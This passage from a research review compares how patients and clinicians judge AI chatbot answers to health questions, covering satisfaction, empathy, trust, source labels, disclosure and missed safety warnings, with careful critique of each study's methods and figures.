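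*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and clinician replies to 59 messages that Stanford patients had sent to their clinics, taken from the electronic health record. The researchers generated the AI replies between December 2023 and January 2024, using GPT-4 and a model run by Stanford's own health system. Six clinicians rated both sets of replies for information quality and empathy. Thirty volunteers from a research registry rated their satisfaction with the replies, with three volunteers rating each one. The volunteers were more satisfied with the AI replies (3.96) than with the clinicians' replies (3.05).

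However, the researchers showed the volunteers only one version of the AI replies, chosen because the clinicians had rated it best. The study shows that ordinary readers like AI replies that clinicians have already approved, but not whether they would have picked the same version. The volunteers also had not written the messages being answered. The AI replies were nearly six times as long as the clinicians', so the volunteers were often comparing a full explanation with a line or two.

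Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction does not always match clinicians' judgement. For example, volunteers were most satisfied with AI replies about cardiology, while clinicians gave their highest marks for quality and empathy to replies about endocrinology, which covers conditions such as diabetes. But volunteers rated the two specialties almost equally, with averages of 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology. The standard errors (roughly how far each average would shift if the team repeated the study with new raters) were 0.14 and 0.19, both larger than the gap, so the order could easily reverse. The two groups also rated different things, and a reply can be accurate and kind but still leave someone dissatisfied because it tells them to wait for a test.

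### When patients prefer the human answer

In one study, patients and physicians disagreed about whether ChatGPT or a patient handbook gave better answers about inflammatory bowel disease, a group of long-term gut illnesses. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took 263 questions from a Chinese handbook and compared the handbook's answers, written mostly by specialists, with those GPT-3.5 gave in September 2023. Three specialists and three patients rated all the answers without being told who had written them. Overall, the raters preferred ChatGPT's answers 48.4 per cent of the time, and both groups found them more complete than the handbook's.

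Yan and colleagues also report that patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic, while physicians saw no difference. However, their overall average is higher for ChatGPT (4.06) than for the doctors (3.99). If patients favoured the doctors and physicians saw no difference, the overall average should also favour the doctors, so the description or the figures may be reversed. The result is therefore not good evidence that patients find doctors more empathetic.

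There is firmer evidence that patients prefer human answers on treatment decisions. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. On general education, their ratings of the chatbot's and physicians' replies did not differ significantly for completeness or trustworthiness. But when the message called for a medical decision, they rated the chatbot's replies "slightly" or "not" trustworthy 49 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the physicians'. Patients in *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication* scored gastroenterologists' answers about treatment at 4.54 and ChatGPT's at 4.21, and said they liked the specialists' brevity and focus. Their scores for answers on basic facts about the disease did not differ significantly.

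These patients distinguished between replies that explain an illness and replies that help someone decide what to do, and many thought the AI was worse at helping with decisions. This fits the Verasight poll, in which most people trusted only a human provider to adjust their medicines.

In other settings, the two groups agree that the AI's answers are better. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), licensed therapists rated ChatGPT's answers above those of human therapists on all six qualities judged, and members of the public tended to agree. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pooled empathy ratings from patients, clinicians and third parties and found that AI scored about one standard deviation higher. At most, these studies show that patients are often harsher than clinicians when rating the AI, though the two groups usually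 agree on whether it does better than a human.

### Who notices the mistakes

Patients and clinicians may differ more in how they respond to a mistake. In the German study, at least one specialist flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful. Specialists rated those answers 3.93 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest, and 3.84 for correctness, compared with 4.62. Patients' scores for empathy and usefulness were no lower for the flagged answers than for the others. (The abstract lists the two pairs of figures in opposite orders. The full text makes clear that both scores fell, and only that reading fits the overall correctness score of 4.51.)

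Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming and conclude that patients cannot recognise dangerous advice by themselves. Their data don't establish this, because they asked patients whether an answer would have helped and never asked them to look for harm. A patient could find an answer helpful and still doubt part of it.

Specialists also disagreed among themselves. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three specialists raised the concern, and the other two saw nothing harmful. Specialists' lower scores for flagged answers may come largely from the one who objected. If that person rated an answer's usefulness two points lower than the others did, the average of the three would drop by about 0.67, almost exactly the difference between flagged and unflagged answers.

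Still, patients would struggle to spot the kinds of problems that specialists found. Most involved too much or too little testing or treatment, or too little explanation. To recognise one of them, a reader had to know that gallstones larger than three centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer. Patients would not notice that a warning was missing if they did not know the answer should include it.

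Specialists identified potential harm in about 5 per cent of their assessments of ChatGPT's answers and 16.6 per cent of their assessments of the website physicians' answers, so patients' preference for ChatGPT does not mean they were choosing the more dangerous adviser. They would have had the same difficulty with the physicians' mistakes, which were more common.

The bowel disease study is further evidence that patients and clinicians judge accuracy differently. Its physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while its patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, made some glaring errors. For example, it mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes and then would not correct the mistake. However, the study had only three patient and three physician raters, and two of the six said near the end that they could tell the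 two writing styles apart. Physicians who recognised their colleagues' style may have trusted those answers more.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with newer models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same 30 questions from a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten people without medical training rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and advice about urgency, and lowest on potential harm. The lay raters liked all three about equally.

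However, the lay raters scored how easy an answer was to understand, how actionable it was and how much they trusted it, not its accuracy or harm. Three models could really be equal on all of those measures. There were also few blatant errors to miss, since physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1 per cent of their ratings for any model. The lay raters were all university students or graduates, with an average age of about 25, so they may not resemble the people who most need help with a health question.

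Afolabi and colleagues also found that the ChatGPT answers physicians scored as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. Lay readers tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians thought them more accurate. Each pattern rests on 30 answers, and the team compared five physician scales with three lay scales for each model, so one or two associations could arise by chance. If the ChatGPT pattern is real, patients may have the most difficulty understanding the answers that physicians would most like them to have.

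None of these studies put known errors into the answers and asked both groups to find them. Such a test would need to include mistakes like the wrong date AMIE gave for an operation, which a physician corrected but the patient was best placed to notice.

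## What makes each group trust an AI answer?

Most people cannot check an AI's answer about their own illness, so they judge it by what they can see, such as its wording, its level of detail and the name attached to it. Physicians can compare the answer with what they already know. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in type 2 diabetes. They asked patients in China about the AI systems they use, and had physicians score AI answers to questions the patients reported asking. People with diabetes have many reasons to ask a chatbot, because they decide every day what to eat, how much to exercise and when to take their medicine, and many in China get little time with a specialist.

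### Patients who already used AI

Chen and colleagues recruited 21 adults aged 33 to 65, online and in person, in four northern provinces. Twelve lived in rural areas and five had no formal schooling, whereas the lay raters for Afolabi and colleagues were students and graduates. All 21 had already used AI for questions about diabetes, so the sample excludes people who distrust AI too much to try it.

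Patients rated ten statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree) and took part in interviews of 35 to 55 minutes. They also wrote down 784 questions they had asked an AI, about 37 per patient, copying them out or paraphrasing from memory. The list is good evidence of what patients want to know, but people forget what they typed and may leave out anything embarrassing.

Patients gave AI 9.05 out of 10 for convenience and 8.14 for overall satisfaction, but only 5.62 for its ability to tailor advice to their own condition. Chen and colleagues also report a score of 5.10 for psychological support, which they treat as the patients' lowest rating.

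If the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper lists the statements in the right order, the score of 5.10 shows moderate worry about relying on AI too much, rather than a view of its emotional support. They attribute the score to the seventh statement, which in the appendix is about worrying that over-reliance on AI could delay medical care. The statement about comfort and support is the eighth. Similarly, they describe a score of 8.19 as accessibility, but the appendix ties it to the statement that AI's information is accurate and reliable. The interviews do support the point about emotional support, since patients described AI's replies to anxiety as robotic and impersonal.

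### Physicians and a 120-point scale

Five endocrinologists, one rehabilitation physician and one cardiologist scored the answers. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone who had worked on diabetes AI or had a financial interest in it, which makes this panel more independent than the one in the AMIE study.

The physicians and researchers cut the 784 questions to 66, keeping common ones and rarer ones where a wrong answer could do harm. The researchers asked each question in a fresh session with GPT-4-turbo (through ChatGPT) and three Chinese systems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and ERNIE Bot 4.5. Each physician scored all 264 answers on five criteria: accuracy (30 points), safety (30), clarity (20), integrity, meaning completeness (20), and action orientation, meaning practical steps (20).

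The physicians gave accuracy and safety the most weight because they thought good writing could not make up for dangerous advice. But the points are added together, so high marks elsewhere can still make up for a low safety score. An answer with zero for safety and full marks on everything else would score 90, higher than the average scores of Kimi (86.46) and ERNIE Bot (88.36).

| Topic | Questions | Example | Average score out of 120 |
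|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 9 | Can type 2 diabetes be cured? | 99.19 |
| Diet | 14 | Can I eat fruit? | 96.53 |
| Exercise | 4 | When is the best time to exercise? | 96.39 |
| Complications | 10 | What is diabetic foot? | 93.14 |
| Life and psychology | 11 | Does poor sleep affect blood sugar? | 92.07 |
| Medication interpretation | 10 | Why is my fasting blood sugar always high? | 90.61 |
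| Medication guidance | 8 | Do I need lifelong medication? | 88.44 |

"Medication interpretation" is a misleading name, since these questions are mostly about blood sugar readings and symptoms. An earlier version of *Between Knowledge and Care* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) uses the clearer name "symptom interpretation".

Scores differ by nearly 17 points between the best and worst models, compared with about 11 between the best and worst topics. ChatGPT averaged 103.07 and DeepSeek 97.51. The differences between models and topics can also combine. DeepSeek's accuracy score fell from about 27 out of 30 on factual questions to about 20 on medication guidance, while ChatGPT's fell by about five points. After weeks of sound answers about what diabetes is, someone may reasonably come to trust the assistant and then carry that trust over to questions about insulin, where it is less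 reliable.

### Where patients and physicians agreed

Both groups wanted AI to explain things but doctors to make the decisions. One patient said they would always follow their doctor if the AI disagreed. A physician was happy for patients to bring printed AI answers to the clinic but would not accept an AI telling someone to adjust their insulin dose. Both groups also liked the idea of patients using AI to prepare for appointments, which Chen and colleagues call the "pre-visit primer" role. A patient said chatting with AI first showed them what to ask the doctor and saved time.

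The groups also agreed that AI handles emotion badly and gives advice that is too general. One patient wanted an AI that understood their condition instead of repeating a template. A physician complained that AI lists healthy foods without turning them into a plan that fits the patient's culture, budget and other illnesses.

The two groups did not reach these three agreements fully independently, although Chen and colleagues argue that their independence makes the agreements especially strong. Before the physicians settled the scoring criteria, the researchers gave them a summary of patients' questions and recurring concerns. Interviewers also raised the division of roles with both groups, asking patients whether AI should supplement or replace doctors and physicians where nobody should use it. The agreement about roles is still credible because it matches what Americans told pollsters about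 medicines.

The study's design partly explains the demand for better personalisation. The AI received each question without any information about the person asking, and the researchers turned off the systems' memory where they could. A physician who received only the words "Can I eat fruit?" could not tailor the answer either. Patients' complaints about templates are better evidence because they come from everyday use.

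In the interviews, a patient and a physician also both valued knowing the source of advice, though Chen and colleagues do not count this among the three agreements. The patient said that seeing where the advice came from, such as official guidelines, would be reassuring. The physician wanted to know whether a claim rested on a national guideline or a journal article, because otherwise they could not decide how much weight to give it.

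### What each group looked for

Patients cared most that AI was always available, while physicians focused on missing warnings and on what might happen if a patient acted on incomplete advice. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to what each group compares AI with. For patients, the alternative is often no information at all, while physicians judge the answer by the standard of good clinical care.

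This explanation is plausible, but Brodeur and colleagues used a similar one to explain the opposite result in the AMIE study, where physicians were the more generous group. Because this kind of explanation fits both results, it needs to be tested directly. Researchers could start by asking raters what they were comparing the answers with.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that patients tended to trust answers that seemed helpful and responsive, while physicians looked for accuracy, safety signals and disclaimers. The evidence about physicians is direct. One valued ChatGPT's reminders to consult a doctor, and another said that every answer about changing medication should tell patients to discuss it with a doctor first.

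The evidence about patients is weaker, because nobody showed them answers that were equally helpful but differed in accuracy. The patient who wanted to see official guidelines cared about accuracy. If the appendix is right about the 8.19, patients on average thought AI information was accurate and reliable. They may want accuracy, as physicians do, and believe they are already getting it.

The signs physicians use to judge whether an answer is trustworthy can also be unreliable. Any system can attach a disclaimer to a correct or incorrect answer. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Meng and colleagues report that physicians found phrases such as "consult your doctor for dosage changes" ambiguous when the answer did not explain the reasoning behind them. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that physicians can be satisfied with poorly supported answers.

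### The fluency illusion

Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the impression that medical content is better founded than it is because the language is polished. In their account, a patient reads a clear, confident and well-organised answer, takes the quality of the writing as a sign that the author knows the subject, and acts on the advice without checking it. This reasoning often works with human authors, because people who write clearly about insulin have usually studied it. A language model can write just as smoothly when its content is incomplete.

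Most of the physicians' examples involved something the answer left out. One described an answer that listed the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but played down the need to stop taking it before a scan that uses contrast dye. The dye can affect the kidneys, which clear the drug from the body, and the physician was particularly concerned about older patients having heart scans. A patient who reads a long list of side effects has no reason to suspect something important is missing.

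Another answer correctly named two possible causes of high blood sugar in the morning: a natural rise before waking (the dawn phenomenon) and a rebound after blood sugar drops too low overnight (the Somogyi effect). But it did not suggest testing at 3 a.m., which is how a patient can tell them apart. The difference matters because extra insulin in the evening would make an overnight low worse.

Physicians gave more examples of missing safety information. AI systems recommended 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week but often left out warnings for people with heart problems or diabetic eye disease. An answer about ketogenic diets, which are very low in carbohydrates, covered the pros and cons without clearly warning that people with kidney disease should avoid them. Kimi's answer about low blood sugar, which can be an emergency, gave no guidance on when to eat sugar or call for help.

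The answers that sound most practical could be the riskiest. ERNIE Bot scored highest of the four chatbots for action orientation (17.14 out of 20, against 16.52 for ChatGPT) because it gave direct, step-by-step instructions, but it sometimes left out essential safety conditions. Patients who want to know what to do next might well prefer its answers.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the fluency illusion from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine over human judgement. Someone under the fluency illusion may have only one opinion to go on, and misjudges how well founded it is. Patients' promise to follow the doctor when the doctor and the AI disagree therefore offers limited protection. If neither mentions a scan the patient needs, there is no disagreement to notice.

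However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the illusion misleads patients. They drew the idea from physicians' comments, and no patient read the answers that the physicians scored. The German study and the one by Afolabi and colleagues are consistent with the early part of the chain, because lay readers in both gave similar scores to answers that physicians rated differently. Neither study tracked what readers did next.

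It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from fluency. Patients might be just as likely to overlook the missing metformin warning in a clumsy answer, because they have never heard of it. Researchers could test this by giving some patients a polished answer and others a badly written one, both without the warning. If patients trusted both equally, better medical information would help them more than plainer signals about the quality of the writing.

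### How much weight the diabetes study can bear

The study included 21 patients and seven physicians, all in China, so it is better at suggesting reasons for trust than at showing how common those reasons are. The patients rated whichever AI products they used in daily life, while the physicians rated four set models. Any difference between the groups could therefore come partly from the products. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend having both groups rate the same answers.

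The physicians objected most strongly to AI advising on doses, but none of the 66 questions was about whether to change a dose. None mentioned ketogenic diets either, so that example may come from a physician's wider experience with AI. The score of 88.44 for medication guidance covers mostly general questions, such as whether starting insulin means the disease is severe. Scores for dosing questions might well be lower.

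The researchers also tested single answers, so nobody could ask a follow-up question. A patient who mentioned kidney disease in a second message might have received the missing warning. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these omissions.

The two versions of the paper report the same scores but describe the work differently. The October 2025 version gives both 35 and 21 as the number of patients, and both five and seven as the number of physicians. It calls the 784 questions authentic, while the 2026 version says that patients reported them, partly from memory. The versions also differ on whether the better models were more or less consistent than the weaker ones. The larger standard deviations for ChatGPT and DeepSeek support the 2026 version's claim that the better models were less consistent. These discrepancies don't change the main findings, but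 they are a reason not to read much into small differences between scores.

### What a label does to trust

The diabetes patients knew they were asking an AI. Someone reading a health website or a message from a clinic may not know who wrote it, and a label may be the only clue. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the label from that of the text. They took 75 health questions with answers by certified professionals and had GPT-4 answer the same questions at a similar length. Two researchers checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and kept only those they both approved.

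Each of 142 online participants read six answers, written either all by professionals or all by GPT-4. Three were labeled as coming from AI and three as coming from human professionals, regardless of who wrote them. Participants did not know that the labels could be false. After each answer, they used a five-point scale to rate 13 statements about how trustworthy it seemed, such as whether it appeared objective.

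| Who wrote the answer | Trust when the label named human professionals | Trust when the label named AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Participants trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals' under either label, by an average of 0.08 points. The label had a larger effect, as participants trusted the same kind of text an average of 0.22 points less when it was labeled as AI.

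The order reverses when answers are labelled honestly, which is the comparison that matters most in practice. Professionals' answers labelled as human scored 4.01, and GPT-4's answers labelled as AI scored 3.87. In the Duke experiment by Cavalier and colleagues, the AI replies' lead was more than twice as large as the amount by which the AI label lowered ratings, so honestly labelled AI replies would probably still have scored higher. Whether AI keeps its lead when labelled honestly may therefore depend on how much better its text is.

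Participants' comments help explain the penalty. Some trusted professionals more because they had learned facts in school, while AI had learned from all kinds of online sources. Others thought AI knew more than any one person because it had access to more databases. One participant said an AI label made them read more critically, and another said labels made no difference to them.

Sun and colleagues also recorded the eye movements, heart activity and skin temperature of 40 people as they read in a laboratory. Eye movements varied with both the true source and the label, and the heart and skin measurements varied with the label. A computer model used these signals to tell high trust from low trust with 73 per cent accuracy. These signals also reflect effort and stress, so they cannot measure trust alone. Still, the results suggest that a label affects how people read an answer as well as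 how they score it afterwards.

More critical reading is useful if it helps people achieve calibrated trust, meaning they trust advice more when it is more reliable. A label that lowers trust in good and bad answers equally makes people more cautious but no better at telling them apart. In this experiment, the AI label lowered trust in sound answers. The researchers had removed any answers that seemed harmful, so they couldn't check whether the label also made readers more likely to notice harmful ones.

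In Sun and colleagues' study, trust did not depend on whether an answer covered general information, symptoms or treatment. This seems to conflict with the cancer study in which patients often distrusted a chatbot's advice on medical decisions. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues' participants were reading about treatments for conditions like burns, not making decisions about their own health, and nine in ten were aged 18 to 34.

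### A summary that most readers preferred

In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) surveyed 275 Australians about AI in general, then showed them two short summaries of the same fictional consultation. In it, a doctor talks to a woman who cares for her grandmother, who has dementia and has just left hospital. GPT-4 wrote one summary and a practising general practitioner wrote the other. Participants did not know which was which.

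About 71 per cent of participants said the AI's summary captured the key issues better, and the same share would rather receive it. Almost 62 per cent also found it more empathetic. Yet only 53.8 per cent correctly identified which summary the AI had written, which is close to chance.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the doctor. The doctor's summary misspelled the carer's name and mentioned the carer's age and a video call, neither of which appeared in the short excerpt participants read. It also left out the grandmother's growing frailty, which the AI's summary included. With only one pair of texts, we can't tell whether readers prefer AI summaries in general or just preferred the better of these two.

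The survey shows a gap between what people say about AI and how they choose. In it, 42.2 per cent agreed that they would trust a summary less if they suspected that AI had written it, while 24.7 per cent disagreed. But most of the participants who correctly identified the AI's summary thought it captured the key issues better and was more empathetic. These results are compatible, because a person can prefer the clearer summary and still want someone to check it. Participants also may not have thought about who wrote the summaries until the researchers asked them to guess.

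They were much less divided about safeguards, with 90.9 per cent saying that clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of what AI produces and 88.0 per cent saying they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed an AI summary before they saw it. Only 16.4 per cent had high or very high trust in healthcare AI, but 70.2 per cent would use AI summaries if their doctor recommended them. One participant said they did not trust the AI much, but trusted healthcare providers to choose an ethical one.

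Three quarters of participants also agreed that AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information, the kind of error that worried the Chinese physicians. Patients therefore know that these errors occur but can't tell which answers contain them, and a doctor's review would show them. The sample was younger and much better educated than the average Australian, so the exact percentages may not apply to the whole country.

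### People want to be told

Kikuchi reports that 72 per cent of US adults think it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about AI. Most adults in every group that Pew Research Center examined hold this view. According to a Pew table, the share is 68 per cent among adults under 30 and 76 per cent among those aged 65 and over. It is 75 per cent among White adults, 67 per cent among Black adults and 66 per cent among Hispanic adults. Only 7 per cent of all adults call disclosure not too important or not at all important.

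More people want to know about AI use when it is closer to a medical decision. According to Pew results reported in EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI*, 81 per cent want to know when AI analyses their scans or makes a diagnosis, and 80 per cent when it explains lab results. The share falls to 72 per cent for taking notes at an appointment, 64 per cent for ordering refills and 56 per cent for scheduling.

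Most patients do not reliably get this information. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, nearly half of the adults in Pew's survey were unsure whether AI had already been used in their care, and 53 per cent said they had little or no say over whether their provider uses it.

Clinics therefore face a dilemma, because patients may prefer AI-written text, rate it lower once they know its source, and still want to be told. The case for leaving out the label is that patients may be worse off if it makes them discount an accurate reply that a clinician has checked. The label also doesn't indicate quality, and Sun and colleagues found that it lowered trust in professionals' own writing as well as in GPT-4's.

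One reason to disclose AI use is that patients ask for it, and a clinic that hides it because patients might react is deciding for them. The trust penalty is also small, since participants in the label experiment still rated answers labelled as AI an average of 3.82 out of 5. Aiming for the highest trust would favour deception, because the most trusted answers in that experiment were written by GPT-4 and falsely attributed to human professionals. A clinic that sends AI-written messages without a label comes close to the same deception, because patients who write to their doctor will usually assume that the doctor wrote back.

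The case for disclosure is stronger, but a label naming only "AI" or "human professionals", like those in the label experiment, does not describe a message that AI drafted and a clinician corrected. Patients need to know whether a clinician has read and approved the text. Most of the Australians wanted this safeguard, and one of the Chinese physicians asked that a doctor review anything involving a change of medication before the patient sees it. Naming the reviewer might recover some of the trust lost when a message is labelled "AI", though only an experiment with such a label could confirm this. The label would be honest only if the clinician had really checked the message.

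## What emotional tone do patients want, and do clinicians hear the same tone?

Patients and clinicians usually agree that a chatbot's written replies sound warmer than a clinician's. Researchers call this perceived empathy, meaning how much understanding and care for the person asking a reader senses in a reply. There is much less evidence on whether this warmth comforts people who are ill and asking their own questions.

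The claim that chatbots are more empathic than doctors comes largely from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which health professionals judged ChatGPT's replies empathetic almost ten times as often as physicians' replies. The questions came from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, averaged 211 words per reply, compared with 52 for the physicians.

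### Two overlapping meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses have since combined the results of studies like this one. The larger, by Howcroft and colleagues, found an average lead for chatbots of 0.87 standard deviations. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, from July 2026, covers ten studies, but the reviewers could combine empathy scores from only four. The average lead in those four was 1.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60).

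These differences are large, but clinicians' replies would still score higher in many comparisons. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73 per cent of the time with a lead of 0.87, and about 76 per cent of the time with a lead of 1.02.

The smaller analysis adds less support than it seems to, because three of its four studies are also in the larger one. The fourth, Yan and colleagues' study of bowel disease, found almost no difference in empathy overall, and leaving it out raises the average lead to about 1.25. That study's raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the physicians in excerpts from consultations with several exchanges, possibly because the chatbot missed emotional cues that emerged as the conversation went on.

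Clinicians also scored higher than AI on empathy in both of the dermatology studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. In one, physicians found dermatologists' replies more empathetic than those of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Non-physicians tended to agree, but the difference could be due to chance. In the other, researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chat transcripts. Dermatologists used more of them in total than Google's Med-PaLM 2, though the AI used more expressions of compassion.

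It may matter whether the clinician knows the patient. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. In the dermatology study, the dermatologists led GPT-3.5 by 0.99 standard deviations. In the other, which used messages to an internal medicine clinic, GPT-4 led by 0.48, compared with ChatGPT's lead of 1.91 in the Reddit study. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but some of the chatbots' lead probably comes from comparing them with volunteers writing quick answers to strangers.

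### How patients and clinicians rate warmth

Both pooled averages mix scores from patients, clinicians and other raters. Howcroft and colleagues also list the studies individually, so the groups can be separated in some of them.

| Questions and model | Whose replies patients found more empathetic | Whose replies clinicians found more empathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Several specialties, from a German website (GPT-4) | ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's |
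| Thyroid conditions (GPT-4) | ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's |
| Lupus, in Chinese (GPT-4) | No clear difference | ChatGPT's |
| Lupus, in English (GPT-4) | ChatGPT's | No clear difference |
| Multiple sclerosis (GPT-3.5) | ChatGPT's, by a little | No ratings |
| Autism (GPT-4) | No ratings | ChatGPT's |

Neither patients nor clinicians consistently give higher ratings than the other group. The lupus results reversed between English and Chinese, perhaps because a tone that sounds kind in English does not sound the same in Chinese, although the reversal could also be due to chance. Raters do not always prefer the warmer reply either. In the autism study, they preferred the physicians' answers overall 46.9 per cent of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9 per cent, and they found the physicians' answers more useful.

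The multiple sclerosis study had 1,133 patients and was the only one in Howcroft and colleagues' review to use a validated empathy questionnaire. Patients scored replies from 1 to 5 on ten items, and ChatGPT's total was 1.38 points higher than the neurologists'. That is about 0.14 of a point per item, which many patients might not notice, and patients were no more satisfied with ChatGPT's replies. The two reviews disagree on whether these patients knew which replies ChatGPT had written. If they did, the AI label may have lowered its scores.

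The patients who rated replies to cancer messages were less impressed by the chatbot's tone. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, physicians and the chatbot both had a median empathy score of 4 out of 5 for replies to requests for general education, but the physicians received the top score more often.

None of the patients in these studies had asked the questions themselves. Patients in Boston did rate AMIE's empathy in their own conversations, and their scores were lower than those of physicians who read the transcripts, though the two groups used different scales.

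Patients and physicians may also mean different things by empathy. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) describes earlier research in which laypeople tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians thought more about their own emotional experience. By the lay definition, a single kind message from a stranger or a machine can be only partly empathetic.

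### What makes a reply sound caring

Ruben and colleagues also looked for the features that make a reply sound caring. Eleven trained research assistants scored the replies to 65 of the 195 Reddit questions on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Five or six assistants scored each reply, and none of them knew that AI had written any of the replies. The table gives the average scores for ten of the features.

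| Feature of the reply | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Showed active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Used collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Encouraged follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Had a clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Used non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 |
| Validated the person's feelings | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Offered reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Told the person what to do | 1.58 | 1.78 |
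| Praised the person for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 |

Validating a feeling means telling someone that it makes sense, as in "It's understandable that you're feeling anxious." ChatGPT did this more than the physicians did, but the biggest difference was that the physicians seemed rushed. The next biggest differences were in active listening, such as repeating back what the person had said, and in collaborative language. So a clinician could make a message noticeably warmer by slowing down and referring to the patient's own account, without adding many expressions of sympathy.

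Counting the features of a reply can miss what a frightened person most needs to hear. In one exchange, a 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta had read that people who go untreated from infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure covered people who never receive treatment and said the outlook was probably better. ChatGPT acknowledged the anxiety, explained the condition and suggested a mental health professional. Some readers would find its reply kinder than the physician's, but it never addressed the figure that had caused the fear.

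Ruben and colleagues then checked whether the coded features predicted how empathetic online volunteers found each reply. Relational features, such as validation and reassurance, predicted higher scores for both physicians' and ChatGPT's replies. All the features together explained 62 per cent of the variation in scores for physicians' replies but only 22 per cent for ChatGPT's. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's replies resemble each other. If nearly every reply validates the reader's feelings, validation cannot explain why some score higher than others.

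Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found such a pattern in replies to people seeking emotional support on Reddit. They defined ten tactics, including paraphrasing, validation, advice and sharing a similar experience, and marked where each appeared. Most AI replies first paraphrased the problem and validated the feelings, sometimes after expressing sympathy, then alternated advice and information with more comfort. This template fitted 83 to 90 per cent of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but only 40 per cent of replies by people with a background in psychology. In a second set, it fitted 60 to 83 per cent of replies from newer models and 6 per cent of popular comments by Reddit users.

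Length helps a reply seem caring, but other factors matter too. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, medical students found ChatGPT's full replies about breast reconstruction more empathetic than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies had no clear lead. In the study of emotional support, readers gave Llama and Qwen higher empathy scores (4.14 and 4.20) than the human writers (3.71), even though the models' replies were shorter, averaging 147 and 166 words against the humans' 234. Those posts were not medical questions, but the result suggests that a fairly short reply can also sound warm.

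Someone who uses a chatbot for months may well notice that its replies follow a template, but a reader who sees only one reply cannot. This could be why patients in the Chinese diabetes study called AI's comfort robotic and a physician complained that its reassurance was formulaic, while people standing in for patients tend to like it. Researchers could test this by having the same people rate the tenth or twentieth reply as well as the first.

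### The mix of emotions in newer replies

In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' replies with those of two newer models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 100 questions, ten from each of ten specialties, from a telehealth website where people pay to consult verified physicians, and put them to both chatbots in May 2025. Two of the researchers classified each sentence or phrase as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, and ranked the categories in each reply by how much of the text they covered.

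Almost every reply was mainly neutral because most of it was factual. In one reply from each chatbot, fear ranked first, and both of these replies told the person to seek medical attention immediately. The abstract lists this emotion as anger, but the results section lists it as fear, which fits the content. The replies differed in which emotions ranked second and third.

| Emotion ranked second or third | Physicians (of 100 replies) | ChatGPT, GPT-4o (of 100) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (of 100) |
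|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 74 | 100 | 82 |
| Hope | 30 | 27 | 42 |
| Fear | 20 | 29 | 45 |
| Guilt | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Burns and colleagues analysed the categories ranked second and third in each reply separately, and concluded that the chatbots and physicians differed less in how much compassion they expressed than in how they expressed it. Combining the two ranks shows a clearer difference in amount, since compassion was among the three main categories in all of ChatGPT's replies and in about three quarters of the physicians'. Physicians often wrote stock phrases such as "I understand your concern", while a chatbot might name the feeling, as in "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated."

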